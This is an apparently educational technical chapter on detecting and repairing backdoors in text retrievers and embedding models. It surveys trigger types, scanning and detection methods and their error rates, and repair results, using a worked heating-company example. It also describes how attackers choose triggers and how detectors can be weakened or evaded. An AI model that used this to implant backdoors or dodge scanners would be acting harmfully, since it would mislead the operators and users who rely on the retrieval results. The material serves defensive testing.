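| Kind of trigger | Who sets it off | How often | How a tester can meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | The attacker, or someone who copies the attacker's text | Almost never | Try every token the model knows |
| Stock phrase, such as a polite opening | Users, or a prompt template | In every query if the template contains it | Collect phrases from logs and templates |
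| Common word | Users | From under 1% of queries to a large share | Try the frequent words in the logs |
| Name of a product, person or place | Users who ask about it | Varies with its popularity | Try every name in the catalogue |
| Topic | Users who ask about it | Varies with its popularity | Write whole questions on each topic |
| Grammar mistake | Anyone who writes carelessly or in a second language | Probably often | Rewrite queries with mistakes |
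| One particular question | Users who ask it | Often, for common support questions | Ask the questions where a wrong passage would do most harm |

Cheng and colleagues used rare tokens as triggers for the attacker and stock phrases as triggers for ordinary users, who would set off the backdoor without knowing it. The attacker could type a rare token to obtain a false statement and spread it on a public platform, or to distort the figures when a system sorts film reviews. The researchers also expected rare tokens to survive further training on clean data.

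A rare token threatens the heating company mainly if the attacker can get it into other people's queries, for example through a prompt that users copy. Natural triggers are worth more of the tester's time, although rare tokens are easier to test exhaustively.

Long and colleagues found no precise data on grammar mistakes in search queries, though they cite counts of 39 mistakes per 100 words in social media posts and 13.5 in emails. A company can run a grammar checker on its own logs instead.

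### What the attacker gives up by choosing a common word

Suppose the company receives 10,000 questions a day. A trigger word that occurs in 0.8% of them would affect 80 questions a day, few enough to pass for ordinary failures. A word that occurs in a quarter of them would affect 2,500, and customers would soon complain. Long and colleagues wanted a trigger that users produce naturally, but they also warn that too common a trigger would give the backdoor away.

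The best words to test first are those of moderate frequency, perhaps those in 0.1% to 5% of logged queries. Ordinary accuracy tests will probably expose a trigger that occurs in a quarter of all queries, and a trigger that almost nobody types harms few people.

Older research on text classifiers suggests that common words are also generally less effective as triggers. *BadNL* (2020) attributes this to their presence in clean texts, though it notes that they are hard to detect. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) compared four similar adjectives in film reviews, with 5% of the training texts poisoned each time, and the attack succeeded more often the rarer the adjective was. But a rare trigger is an obvious outlier in a poisoned training set, because nearly every text that contains it has the same label, as *BFClass* (2021) points out. As a compromise,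 *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) recommends fairly common words that have little to do with the victim's task.

### Which triggers work best on retrievers

Newer results on retrievers don't show the same penalty for common words. In the fairest comparison, Xu and colleagues trained separate copies of two retrievers to suppress useful evidence in response to a common noun, a question word or a symbol. Every copy had 27,500 clean training examples and 2,752 poisoned ones. The table gives the F1 score of the final answers to triggered questions, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

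| Question set and retriever | Common noun | Question word | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 25.62 | 24.97 | 26.16 |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 26.58 | 24.66 | 26.63 |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 46.71 | 50.54 | 52.35 |
| TriviaQA, Contriever | 46.79 | 51.18 | 52.20 |

Without a trigger, the same models scored 51 to 56 on HotpotQA and 70 to 72 on TriviaQA. The three triggers did nearly equal damage on HotpotQA, but on TriviaQA the noun did over 5 points more damage than the symbol. An attacker can therefore choose a word that users type anyway without weakening the attack. The question word would still be a poor choice, because many users would activate the backdoor.

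The researchers inserted the triggers into these questions. On the 90 unmodified questions that already contained the noun, F1 fell by 31 and 35 points on HotpotQA but only 14 and 16 on TriviaQA, where inserting the noun had lowered it by over 20. So inserting a word is a reasonable but rough substitute for real questions that contain it.

In 2024, Cheng and colleagues compared rare tokens with everyday phrases as triggers. The table shows how often Vicuna, an older language model, gave the attacker's exact answer.

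| Question set | Rare tokens | Everyday phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 90.00% | 89.00% |
| WebQuestions | 74.76% | 90.00% |
| HotpotQA | 75.00% | 60.93% |
| MS MARCO | 80.33% | 74.33% |

This comparison is less fair, because the rare token appeared three times in each question and the phrase only once. The 2021 work on pre-trained models found that the number of insertions during training greatly affects a backdoor's strength. That might explain the result on HotpotQA, where rare tokens did better by 8 to 14 points with all four language models tested. Phrases did better on WebQuestions, but the evidence for this is weak. Their success rates there are all multiples of one thirtieth, so the test may have had only 30 questions.

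Grammar errors vary much more by type. Long and colleagues poisoned the training data with one type of error at a time and measured how often a planted passage reached the top results.

| Type of error | In the top 5 | In the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Preposition | 2.22% | 7.38% |
| Singular or plural noun | 8.96% | 20.62% |
| Article or determiner | 13.19% | 24.21% |
| Word choice | 20.18% | 32.09% |
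| Verb form | 20.37% | 29.28% |

The researchers don't explain the differences between error types. A wrong preposition may change a question's vector too little for the model to learn much from it. They made the word-choice errors by replacing words with synonyms, so a grammar checker may not flag them. A tester with little time should try verb forms and synonyms before prepositions.

### Inserting candidates into fixed queries

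Once she has a list of candidates, the tester can try them all in the same way:

1. Choose 50 ordinary queries on different subjects, and store the top five passages that the suspect model and the reference model return for each.
2. Insert one candidate into all 50 queries and run both models again.
3. For each model, calculate the average shift, which is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity of the old and new lists. A shift of 0 means that the passages are the same, and 1 means that the lists have none in common.
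4. Rank the candidates by the suspect's shift minus the reference model's shift.
5. Count how many of the suspect's 50 lists gained the same passage.
6. Retest the outliers with 50 new queries and with the candidate in other positions.

The count in step 5 is the clearest sign of a backdoor that promotes one document. When Xu and colleagues built such a backdoor, the promoted article reached the top three in every round of the agent's search for at least 99.8% of the triggered questions. A backdoor that suppresses useful evidence may have no single target, so the tester has to rely on the shift.

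A tester may not need the exact trigger. Cheng and colleagues found that their retriever also responded to rare tokens and phrases outside its original set of triggers. The edits by Dai and colleagues also worked on reworded questions, so asking something close to the chosen question should be enough.

The heating company's engineer already suspects that the name of one gas boiler is a trigger in the Spanish model she downloaded. She inserts that name and other candidate triggers into 50 Spanish questions on unrelated subjects. The figures are invented.

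| Inserted text | Shift, original | Shift, in-house version | Shift, download | Download's lists that gained the same passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the gas boiler | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 46 of 50 |
| Name of a heat pump | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 11 of 50 |
| Polite opening phrase | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 2 of 50 |
| Fragment of a Spanish word | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 4 of 50 |

When she adds the boiler's name to a question, most of the downloaded model's results change, and the same passage nearly always comes up. The name doesn't have this effect on the other two models. This is much stronger evidence than the 48 logged questions, because the new questions were about other things until she added the name.

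### Honest models react to words too

Natural triggers carry meaning, so they also change the results of a model without a backdoor. The heat pump's name shifted the original model's results by 0.41 and the downloaded model's by 0.45. A tester who looked only at the second figure might have raised a false alarm, but subtracting the original model's shift leaves 0.04.

Models without a backdoor can also react abnormally to certain words. In *Sticking to the Mean*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched 40 public checkpoints and found 868 "sticky" tokens. Inserting one of these tokens repeatedly pulls the similarity of two sentences towards a fixed value, whatever the sentences mean. On NFCorpus, a retrieval test set, sticky tokens could cut accuracy by over half for certain models. Many were control symbols or fragments of words, but those of one E5 model included "heating" and "carpet".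 A heating company that tested that model without a reference might therefore mistake "heating" for a trigger.

Comparison with a reference model cancels out such a quirk only if both models have it. Two models in the study were built on the same T5 language model and shared a Romanian sticky token, but one had 21 sticky tokens and the other had 16, so fine-tuning can evidently add or remove some. A third model can help, as the last row of the engineer's table shows. The fragment looks suspicious when the original is the only reference, but the in-house version also reacts to it, probably because both newer models have learned Spanish.

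The comparison fails if the suspect and reference models both descend from an earlier model that an attacker backdoored, since both will then react to the trigger. Repeating the test with a reference model from an unrelated publisher can expose this, but it produces more false alarms. For a hosted model, there may be no closely related model to compare it with.

### The cost of trying every token

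Embedding models built on BERT typically have a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. Trying each token in 50 queries takes about 1.5 million encodings per model. A graphics processor that encodes 2,000 short queries a second would finish in about 13 minutes. Searching the company's 34,000 passages for each query adds little time. Newer models can have larger vocabularies, and one with 151,643 tokens needs about 7.6 million encodings.

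To reduce the work in their own search, Chen, Wang and colleagues first removed tokens that no typed text can produce, which left about 23,700 of the 30,522. They then scored the rest on a small sample of sentence pairs and checked only the top 2% on the full set. A tester could similarly try every token on five queries, then try only the top 2% on all 50. This would take about 183,000 encodings instead of 1.5 million, even without removing any tokens, but it might miss a trigger that works only on some subjects.

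There are about 930 million ordered pairs of tokens (30,522 × 30,522). Testing each pair with 50 queries would require 47 billion encodings and take about 270 days on the same processor. Trying every phrase is therefore impractical, so the next section describes methods that search by optimisation instead.

A list of real words covers natural triggers far better than the vocabulary does, because many product names are several tokens long. The company might try 400 product names, the 3,000 most frequent words in its logs and 2,000 common phrases. Testing these takes 270,000 encodings, or just over two minutes.

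### Topics, styles and combinations

Some triggers contain no word that a tester could insert. Clop and Teglia's nutrition backdoor, for example, was activated by questions about nutrition, which share no keyword. To test for such a trigger, the tester has to write perhaps 20 complete questions on each of the company's main topics and compare the lists that the models return. To test for a trigger based on style, she has to rewrite the 50 fixed queries, for instance with wrong verb forms, in a regional dialect or very formally.

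Combinations of trigger words are also hard to test because all the words must appear in the same query. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* describes a backdoor in a language model that activates when a query contains a chosen set of one to five ordinary keywords, in any order. Longer combinations are triggered by accident less often. The attacker finds them by reading manuals and forum discussions and noting which technical terms occur together.

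A tester can do the same with the company's own manuals. 300 technical terms make 44,850 pairs, and trying each pair in 20 queries takes about 900,000 encodings, or seven and a half minutes. Trying all combinations of three terms would take 12 hours. There are nearly 20 billion combinations of five, so she can try only those that occur together in the manuals.

The parts of a trigger can also come from different places. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on language models that puts one keyword in the instruction and another in the user's input. The same method could work on a retriever whose queries combine a template with the user's words. Xu and colleagues' retriever received the user's question joined to a query the agent wrote. Testers should therefore send queries in the exact format the live system uses, including any template.

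*You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to the speaker, also mentions an attack on a language model in which fine-tuning activates the backdoor. No test of the downloaded file could have found it, which is a good reason to repeat the probes after any further training.

### Starting from real queries

Two other tests don't require guessing the trigger, if some logged queries already contain it. One is to rewrite the queries and see which results change. When Long and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase their ungrammatical questions, the share with a planted passage in the top five fell from 6.59% to 0.10%, slightly below the 0.15% for clean questions. The other is to look for queries whose results change much more with the suspect model than with the reference. Rewriting removes mistakes and odd phrasing but usually keeps product names and topics, so it won't expose triggers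 of that kind.

The other test is to insert harmless words into queries. Xu and colleagues added eight ordinary words, one at a time, to 1,000 real questions, 30 of which contained the trigger noun, and measured how much the top three passages changed. With the backdoor that promotes one article, the passages retrieved for triggered questions changed unusually little, presumably because the trigger already determined the result. Testers should therefore examine the questions whose results change least as well as those whose results change most.

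The researchers measured how often the test scored a triggered question above a clean one; guessing would give 50%. For the backdoor that suppresses evidence, the result was on average 45 points away from 50%, close to perfect separation. After they processed the model to hide the backdoor, the distance fell to 15 points, but the attack remained about as strong.

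## Scanning a model for a hidden trigger

Inserting harmless words into logged queries can show which of them behave oddly. It can't show whether the model has a backdoor, because some queries react more than others even in an honest model. Research on detection often runs together three questions that need different evidence:

- Does this model have a backdoor? The operator needs the answer once, before installing a checkpoint.
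- Does this query contain a trigger? The answer matters for every query while the system is in use.
- What is the trigger? Knowing it helps the operator find the passages that the attack promotes and search old logs for affected users.

Trigger inversion mainly helps answer the first question. A program uses optimisation to search for an input pattern that makes the model behave abnormally, and a pattern that works too easily suggests a backdoor. The pattern may also resemble the trigger, which helps with the third question.

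Activation clustering and spectral signatures are methods for finding suspicious queries. Activation clustering sorts the vectors of many queries into two groups and flags the smaller group. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the vectors differ most from their average and scores each query by how far its vector lies along that direction. Both methods rely on the batch containing some triggered queries whose vectors are distinct from the rest.

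Perturbation tests, such as inserting harmless words, also judge queries. They measure how much the model's output changes when a query changes slightly.

### Why scanners for classifiers need labels

Most inversion methods were designed for classifiers, which give each input one of a fixed set of labels. For each label, Neural Cleanse (2019) looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model give other inputs that label. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, it is probably the attacker's target.

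An embedding model has no labels for a scanner to go through, but a defender could train a classifier on its vectors and scan that instead. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) showed why this is unreliable in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*. Their backdoored image encoder gave triggered images the vector of a picture of the digit one. They trained three classifiers on it and ran two scanners on each.

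| Classifier's subject | Neural Cleanse (flags above 2) | ABS (flags above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Animals and vehicles | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Traffic signs | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both scanners found the backdoor only when the classifier had a label for the attacker's target. In a retriever, the target is a passage. The heating company could treat each of its 34,000 passages as a label, but at 20 seconds per search the scan would take eight days. It would also miss any passage the attacker hadn't planted yet.

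### How DECREE searches without labels

Feng and colleagues built a scanner, DECREE, that can be used without knowing the target. It works because this kind of backdoor gives unrelated inputs almost the same vector. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The table gives the average similarity over pairs from 1,024 random images.

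| Encoder | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

The scanner has to find a pattern with this effect without knowing the trigger:

1. It starts with a batch of unrelated images, a random pattern, and a mask that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel.
2. It puts the pattern on every image, computes the vectors and averages the similarity of all pairs.
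3. It adjusts the pattern and the mask to make the mask as small as possible while keeping the average similarity above 0.99.
4. It divides the size of the final mask by the largest size possible, and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1.

Step 3 is a constrained optimisation problem:

minimise ‖m‖₁ subject to average similarity > 0.99

Here ‖m‖₁, the sum of the mask's values, measures the pattern's size. Only a small pattern is evidence of a backdoor, because a large enough pattern works on any encoder. If the pattern covers every image completely, all the images become identical and their similarity is 1.

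In tests on image encoders, DECREE flagged 330 of the 333 backdoored ones and 2 of the 111 clean ones. In a speed test on small encoders, each scan took 15 to 20 seconds. An encoder trained specifically to evade DECREE scored 0.14, above the threshold, so it wasn't flagged, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%.

These results come from strong backdoors. For attacks with an image target, the researchers kept only encoders with a success rate of at least 99%. They also found that DECREE may miss stealthier attacks and triggers that spread over the whole image.

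The same idea should work on a retriever backdoor that sends every triggered query to one document, like the one Clop and Teglia built. It would probably miss the grammar-mistake attack. Long and colleagues' retriever still found a correct passage for 48% of the questions with mistakes, so the vectors of those questions can't all be close together.

### From pixels to words

DECREE can't search for text triggers because its method relies on small adjustments. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether that helps, but it can't change a word by a small amount. Later scanners work instead with the vectors that a language model turns tokens into. They insert an invented vector that matches no token and adjust it smoothly.

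*LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) scans two similar language models, BERT and RoBERTa, for attacks that give every triggered sentence an output vector the attacker chose in advance. It adjusts the inserted vectors until the output is far from the sentence's normal output and nearly the same for different sentences. If 30 attempts find no such output, the model passes.

| Model | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models missed |
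|---|---|---|
| BERT, base size | 0 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| BERT, large | 8 of 120 | 8 of 120 |
| RoBERTa, base size | 13 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| RoBERTa, large | 8 of 120 | 27 of 120 |
| All | 29 of 480 | 40 of 480 |

The scanner's overall accuracy was 92.8%, but its accuracy varied widely between models. It missed more than a fifth of the backdoors in large RoBERTa models, where the search is harder. The researchers also tuned it for each type of model, using five backdoored examples made with one of the attacks in the test. An operator with an unfamiliar model would have to make such examples or guess the settings.

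The method can also detect triggered inputs and locate the trigger in them. Once the scanner has found an abnormal output vector, a monitor can compare it with the output for each new input. In most of the experiments, outputs for triggered inputs matched the signs of over 90% of the vector's coordinates, while outputs for clean inputs matched fewer than 70%. When an output matches, the monitor deletes words from the input a few at a time until the output returns to normal, and the deleted words contain the trigger.

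In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scanned the text encoders of CLIP and two similar models. These models are closer to retrievers because they give captions and pictures comparable vectors, which a search can match. In the backdoored encoders, the trigger drew most of the model's attention, and the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence became similar. Their scanner looks for an inserted vector that has this effect, changes the meaning of the sentence, and moves the output away from that of a trusted reference model.

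The tests covered 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean models, and each scan took about five and a half minutes. The scanner found 89% of the backdoored models. In one set of CLIP tests, it wrongly flagged about 40 of 300 clean models. Among SigLIP models, it flagged no clean ones but missed a fifth of those with backdoors.

The false alarms occur because OpenAI's official CLIP model has a natural weakness that looks like a backdoor. Inserting the right vector makes the model ignore the rest of the sentence. Wang and colleagues try to tell the two apart by checking how the loss changes around the vector they found. The loss tends to form a smooth bowl around an implanted backdoor and is irregular around a natural weakness. The false alarms on CLIP remained after this check.

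Without the reference model, the scanner found none of the backdoors in the CLIP test. This gives weight to the objection by Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, that anyone who has a clean model for the task could simply use it. The heating company could do so, since its own Spanish version is nearly as accurate as the download. A scan is more useful when the clean model is much worse at the task than the suspect one.

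The same study recovered actual trigger words in tests on ten small language models that classified film reviews, five of them poisoned. Its method scores every token, keeps the best 20 and extends them to phrases of up to three tokens. It separated the poisoned models from the clean ones, and the exact trigger ranked first or second in the two poisoned models for which the study lists three-token phrases. The researchers had to exclude words like "magnificent", which push a review towards "positive" in any model, much as the heat pump's name changes the results of a clean retriever.

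Most newer scanners are for models that handle images. *TokenScanner* (2026) tries the whole vocabulary on adapters for image generators and returns a verdict with a list of candidate triggers. *EntropyScan* (2026) examined 192 models that answer questions about pictures and found 97% of the backdoored ones with no false alarms. None of these results comes from testing clean and backdoored text retrievers, so the error rates are only a rough guide to how well scanning would work on them.

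### Seven detectors on a backdoored retriever

The most direct evidence on retrievers comes from a test on queries, in which Xu and colleagues tried seven detectors on their retrievers with the same 1,000 MuSiQue questions as in the word-insertion test. Thirty of the questions contain the trigger noun, and the detectors were run without labels showing which ones.

The measure is again AUROC, which is how often a detector scores a triggered question above a clean one. Guessing gives 50%. At 0%, a detector separates the two groups as perfectly as at 100%, but with the scores reversed. The table therefore gives the average distance from 50, so the maximum is 50. The attacker had done nothing to hide these backdoors.

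| Detector | Backdoor that suppresses evidence | Backdoor that promotes one document | What the detector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 46.53 | 40.39 | Query vectors |
| Top-k instability | 44.63 | 33.95 | Lists of results |
| Activation clustering | 41.22 | 35.29 | Query vectors |
| PICCOLO-style inversion | 39.99 | 26.72 | Weights and a clean reference |
| Neural Cleanse-style inversion | 38.23 | 24.98 | Weights and a clean reference |
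| STRIP | 20.59 | 22.31 | Lists of results |
| RAP | 11.35 | 6.33 | Query vectors |

The top-k instability test inserts eight harmless words into a query and compares the lists of results. RAP inserts the same words but measures how far the query's vector moves. STRIP joins the first half of a query to the second halves of eight others and measures how varied the retrieved passages are.

The two inversion rows come from separate runs of one program, so they don't confirm each other. The program looks for an inserted vector u that makes this quantity as large as possible:

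shift in the suspect model − ½ × shift in the clean reference

The shift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a query's vectors with and without u. This resembles the subtraction in the engineer's hand-made test. With her figures, the gas boiler's name scores 0.84 − 0.19 = 0.65 and the heat pump's name scores 0.45 − 0.21 = 0.24. Once the program has found u, it scores each question by how closely any of the question's tokens resembles u.

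Most of these detectors also work on a hosted model, because they use the vectors the provider returns and lists of results the operator can produce. Inversion doesn't work there because it needs the model's weights.

Even the detectors with the top scores would produce many false alarms because triggered questions are rare. An AUROC of 96.5% corresponds roughly to flagging 90% of the triggered questions and 10% of the clean ones. That would be 27 of the 30 triggered questions and 97 of the 970 clean ones, so only 22% of the flagged questions would contain the trigger.

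An operator could still find the trigger from those 124 questions, because the trigger noun would appear in 22% of the flagged questions but only 3% of the whole set. The operator can list the words that are much more common among flagged questions and test each one by inserting it into new queries.

Another difficulty is knowing whether high or low scores are suspicious. For the backdoor that promotes one document, activation clustering had an average AUROC of only 68.14%, but the average distance from 50% was 35.29 points. The scores must therefore have been reversed in some runs, perhaps a quarter of them. A researcher who has the correct labels can allow for this, but an operator without them has to examine both the highest and lowest scores.

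The scores also don't show whether a model has a backdoor, as Xu and colleagues point out. The researchers give no results for an unmodified retriever on the same questions. Questions that share a noun often share a subject, so their vectors may stand apart from the rest in a clean model too. An operator should run the detector on a reference model and look for groups that stand apart only in the suspect model. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also warns that such detectors are sensitive to the layer and the distance measure.

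With only 30 triggered questions, differences of a few points between the best detectors could easily be due to chance. The study found that an attacker can weaken top-k instability and most of the other signals while the backdoor keeps working.

### How the test backdoors affect the results

Researchers have to make the backdoors they use to test detectors, and a detector's accuracy depends on how they make them. Yan, Mo and colleagues showed this with three detectors for text classifiers in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024). They first ran the detectors on 140 models from a public competition.

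| Detector | Clean models judged correctly | Backdoored models judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO (trigger inversion) | 96% | 81% |
| DBS (trigger inversion) | 83% | 69% |
| Meta classifier | 100% | 69% |

The meta classifier learns to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights. The researchers then made their own backdoored models with normal, unusually light and unusually heavy training on the poisoned data. They compared the results across 18 combinations of two datasets, three kinds of trigger and the three detectors. Light and heavy training each made the backdoor harder to detect than normal training in 12 of the 18 combinations. In the worst case, the meta classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

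Inversion fails for different reasons after light and heavy training. After light training, the real trigger works well enough for the attacker, but its loss is still high, so a scanner that finds it may not flag it as a trigger. After heavy training, only the exact trigger works. Similar patterns have little effect, so nothing guides the search towards it. The meta classifier fails on heavily trained models because their weights are unlike any in its training data.

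Even when backdoors were trained normally, PICCOLO found almost none of them on one of the two datasets, a set of film reviews, although it had scored 81% in the competition. Single-word triggers were easier to detect than whole sentences or unusual sentence structures, which suggests that triggers such as grammar mistakes would also be hard to find.

These figures come from classifiers built on one language model, so they don't transfer to retrievers, but the problem with the test sets probably applies to retrievers too. Wei and colleagues, for example, left out backdoored models whose training hadn't fully converged, and an attacker has no reason to avoid such models.

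### Reading a pass, a flag and a false alarm

Suppose that one in a hundred models from unknown accounts has a backdoor (an invented figure) and that a scanner has the overall error rates of *LMSanitator*. Among 1,000 such models, the scanner would flag about nine of the ten backdoored ones and 60 of the 990 clean ones.

A pass would then lower the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%, assuming the attack resembles those in the scanner's test. If the scanner missed half of the unfamiliar backdoors, a pass would lower the chance only to 0.5%. A pass would be even weaker evidence for a model with a few edited weights, such as those made by Dai and colleagues, because those edits work on particular questions and may not produce a general pattern to find. A useful record of a pass therefore names the scanner, the reference model and the kinds of trigger the scanner can find. Someone can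 later check a result recorded as "no single inserted token moved unrelated queries to one place", but "clean" is too vague to check.

Only 9 of 69 flags, or 13%, would be correct, so a flagged model needs a second test. If the heating company's engineer scanned the Spanish download and the inserted vector resembled pieces of the gas boiler's name, she could type that name into new questions. She has already done this by hand, and the same passage came up in 46 of 50 lists. Together, the two results would be strong evidence of a backdoor. If the inserted vector resembled no real token, she could still use it to score the logged questions and read the closest matches.

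To check for a false alarm, she should run the same scan on the laboratory's original, the in-house version and, as with inserted words, a model from an unrelated publisher. If they all react to a similar pattern, the most likely cause is a harmless quirk, such as a sticky token or a natural weakness like the one in CLIP.

The company should record even a harmless quirk. If a common word moves every query's vector towards the same region, someone with a wiki account could write a passage whose vector lies there, without touching the model. The engineer should add the word to the list she uses to check the corpus.

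If she can neither confirm nor explain a flag, she can still reject the download and keep the in-house version, without proving that anyone meant harm.

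## Repairing or replacing a suspect retriever

The heating company can drop the Spanish download because its in-house version is nearly as good. An operator without a comparable replacement may want to repair the suspect model instead. In September 2026, Xu and colleagues tried to repair their backdoored E5 retriever by training it further on clean pairs, by pruning it, and by planting a known backdoor and then removing it. None of these methods restored the answers to triggered questions.

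### Why clean training leaves a backdoor in place

Clean fine-tuning continues the retriever's training on pairs the defender trusts, hoping the model will forget the backdoor because the new data never reinforces it. But training changes the weights only to lower the loss on the pairs it uses. In the library example, the clean loss is 0.85 for both the clean encoder and the backdoored one, which moves questions containing the town's name towards the loan advertisement. Removing the backdoor would therefore not lower the loss on clean pairs.

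Adding a single corrective pair changes this, because training can then lower the loss by undoing the backdoor. If the defender pairs a question containing the town's name with the opening hours, the loss on that pair is 1.28 for the backdoored encoder and 0.98 for the clean one. However, the defender has to know which name to include.

Real encoders use the same weights for clean and triggered questions, so clean training may still damage a backdoor by accident. This is less likely when the clean pairs contain little that is new to the model. The defender in the test had 27,500 clean pairs, the same number the attacker had used to keep the model accurate, and many of them were probably the same pairs.

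Pruning is meant to remove a backdoor by deleting the parts of the model that carry it. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes *fine-pruning*, which removes the neurons that clean inputs rarely activate and then fine-tunes the model on clean data. Those neurons may respond to the trigger instead. Xu and colleagues tested a simpler version, setting the smallest 30% of the weights in most layers to zero and keeping them there during fine-tuning. The weights that matter to a backdoor aren't necessarily small, so pruning by activity might have worked better.

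The table gives F1 scores for the final answers. The backdoor suppresses useful evidence when a question contains the trigger noun.

| Model | HotpotQA, clean | HotpotQA, triggered | TriviaQA, clean | TriviaQA, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 53.99 | 25.62 | 72.35 | 46.71 |
| After clean fine-tuning | 55.51 | 25.46 | 70.62 | 47.50 |
| After pruning and fine-tuning | 54.16 | 25.52 | 71.74 | 47.64 |

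After clean fine-tuning, the gap between clean and triggered scores was still 28.64 to 30.05 points on HotpotQA and 23.12 to 24.10 on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA gap had been 25.64 points, and it narrowed mostly because the clean score fell. These are the best results for each method, because the researchers trained for 5 to 30 passes through the data and chose the version with the highest triggered score. Longer training didn't consistently help.

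### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

In the third method, BPO, the defender trains the model to respond wrongly to a trigger of their own, then trains it to respond correctly again. If the defender's backdoor shares enough of the model's weights with the attacker's, removing it should also damage the attacker's.

Xu and colleagues tried two versions of the defender's backdoor. In one, each question with the defender's trigger retrieved the correct passage for some other question. In the other, all of these questions retrieved one chosen document. That document's win rate on 512 training pairs rose to 100% after they planted the backdoor and fell to 0% after they removed it.

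The original backdoor survived both versions of the treatment. On HotpotQA, the triggered F1 score was 28.07 before treatment and 27.54 or 25.99 after it, depending on the version. On TriviaQA, it went from 48.67 to 47.72 or 47.97. No checkpoint that the researchers saved during treatment beat its starting score. The starting scores match those of the backdoor that promotes one article, so this test probably provides no evidence about the backdoor in the table above.

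Suppose the town's name in the library example raises one extra coordinate of the question's vector and the defender's trigger raises another. Training the model to ignore the second coordinate leaves the first unchanged. The defender can't tell beforehand whether the two backdoors are separate in this way.

BPO was designed for image classifiers. Xu and colleagues adapted it to retrieval with their own training schedule, and they leave an effective version to future work. Two backdoors may be more likely to share weights in a classifier, where both must lead to one of a few labels, than in a retriever with millions of passages.

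### Repairs that started from the trigger

Repair has worked well on text encoders when the defender found the triggers first. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, search a suspect encoder for words that give unrelated sentences nearly the same vector. They then repair it by minimising

L = Σ ‖v(x + t) − v(x)‖² + λ Σ ‖v(x) − v₀(x)‖²

Here v(x) is the vector of a clean sentence x, v(x + t) is its vector after the defender inserts a recovered trigger t, and v₀(x) is the clean sentence's vector before the repair. The first term moves the triggered sentence's vector back toward the clean sentence's vector. The second keeps clean sentences' vectors close to their original values, and λ sets the weight of this second term.

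The table shows attack success rates for BERT classifiers of film reviews. NeuBA and POR-2 are attacks on the underlying encoder. A clean model scores above zero because it misclassifies some reviews even without a backdoor.

| Treatment | NeuBA, SST-2 | NeuBA, IMDB | POR-2, SST-2 | POR-2, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training for the task | 75.92% | 11.15% | 99.55% | 99.67% |
| Fine-pruning | 14.64% | 9.13% | 59.94% | 24.56% |
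| Training for the task with recovered triggers | 10.09% | 8.79% | 10.16% | 7.15% |
| Repairing the encoder with the formula above | 8.14% | 10.40% | 8.96% | 8.99% |
| Clean model, for comparison | 8.02% | 9.25% | 8.02% | 9.25% |

Both methods that used the triggers brought the rate close to that of a clean model, and accuracy stayed within half a point. The repair was less complete on a set of offensive posts, where the POR-2 rate was still 46% after the encoder repair, compared with 31% for a clean model.

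Ordinary training sometimes removes a backdoor, as in the first row, where the NeuBA backdoor had almost disappeared on IMDB. *TARE* (2026) found similarly uneven results in image models, where one fine-tuning defence left average attack success at 1.5% on one set of backdoors and 36.9% on another. A method's record on other models is therefore a poor guide to whether it will work on the suspect retriever. Chen and colleagues' tests of BadCSE don't show whether training removes that backdoor, because they kept the encoder frozen.

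Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, also train a classifier to treat clean and triggered texts alike. They compare its accuracy on triggered texts with that of a model retrained from scratch on clean data. In many of the 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, the two differed by less than two percentage points. In the worst case, where the trigger was a sentence structure, the repaired model scored 46.80% and the retrained one 78.50%.

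The same study explains why training a model away from the attacker's target isn't enough. In a classifier, lowering the probability of one label raises the others, so the trigger may lead to a different wrong label. The library's backdoored encoder has the same problem. If the defender pushes only the loan advertisement down the list for questions with the town's name, the history of the building ranks first at 0.54, still ahead of the opening hours at 0.48.

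### What these repairs need, and what they may miss

Chapagain and colleagues estimated the trigger from poisoned training texts. Someone who downloads a finished retriever doesn't have those texts, but the search by Zhao and colleagues needs only the model and some clean text. It missed 14% to 23% of whole-word triggers, but they argue that finding most of an attacker's triggers is enough, because all of them lead to the same abnormal region of the vector space.

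Results on image classifiers suggest more caution. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) suppressed the original trigger, then searched for other patterns with the same effect and found them over 90% of the time. Such optimised patterns can also fool many clean image classifiers, so part of that success may not come from the backdoor. The result is still a good reason to test variants of a trigger after a repair.

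Triggers based on sentence structure or style are harder to remove than trigger words. In *Obliviate* (2024), one training penalty cut attack success from 100% to 7% for a word trigger, but only to 35% for a sentence structure and 32% for a style. Stronger removal can reduce accuracy. An older method tested in *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (2023) lowered average attack success on BERT from 98.63% to 28.80%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 91.49% to 85.53%.

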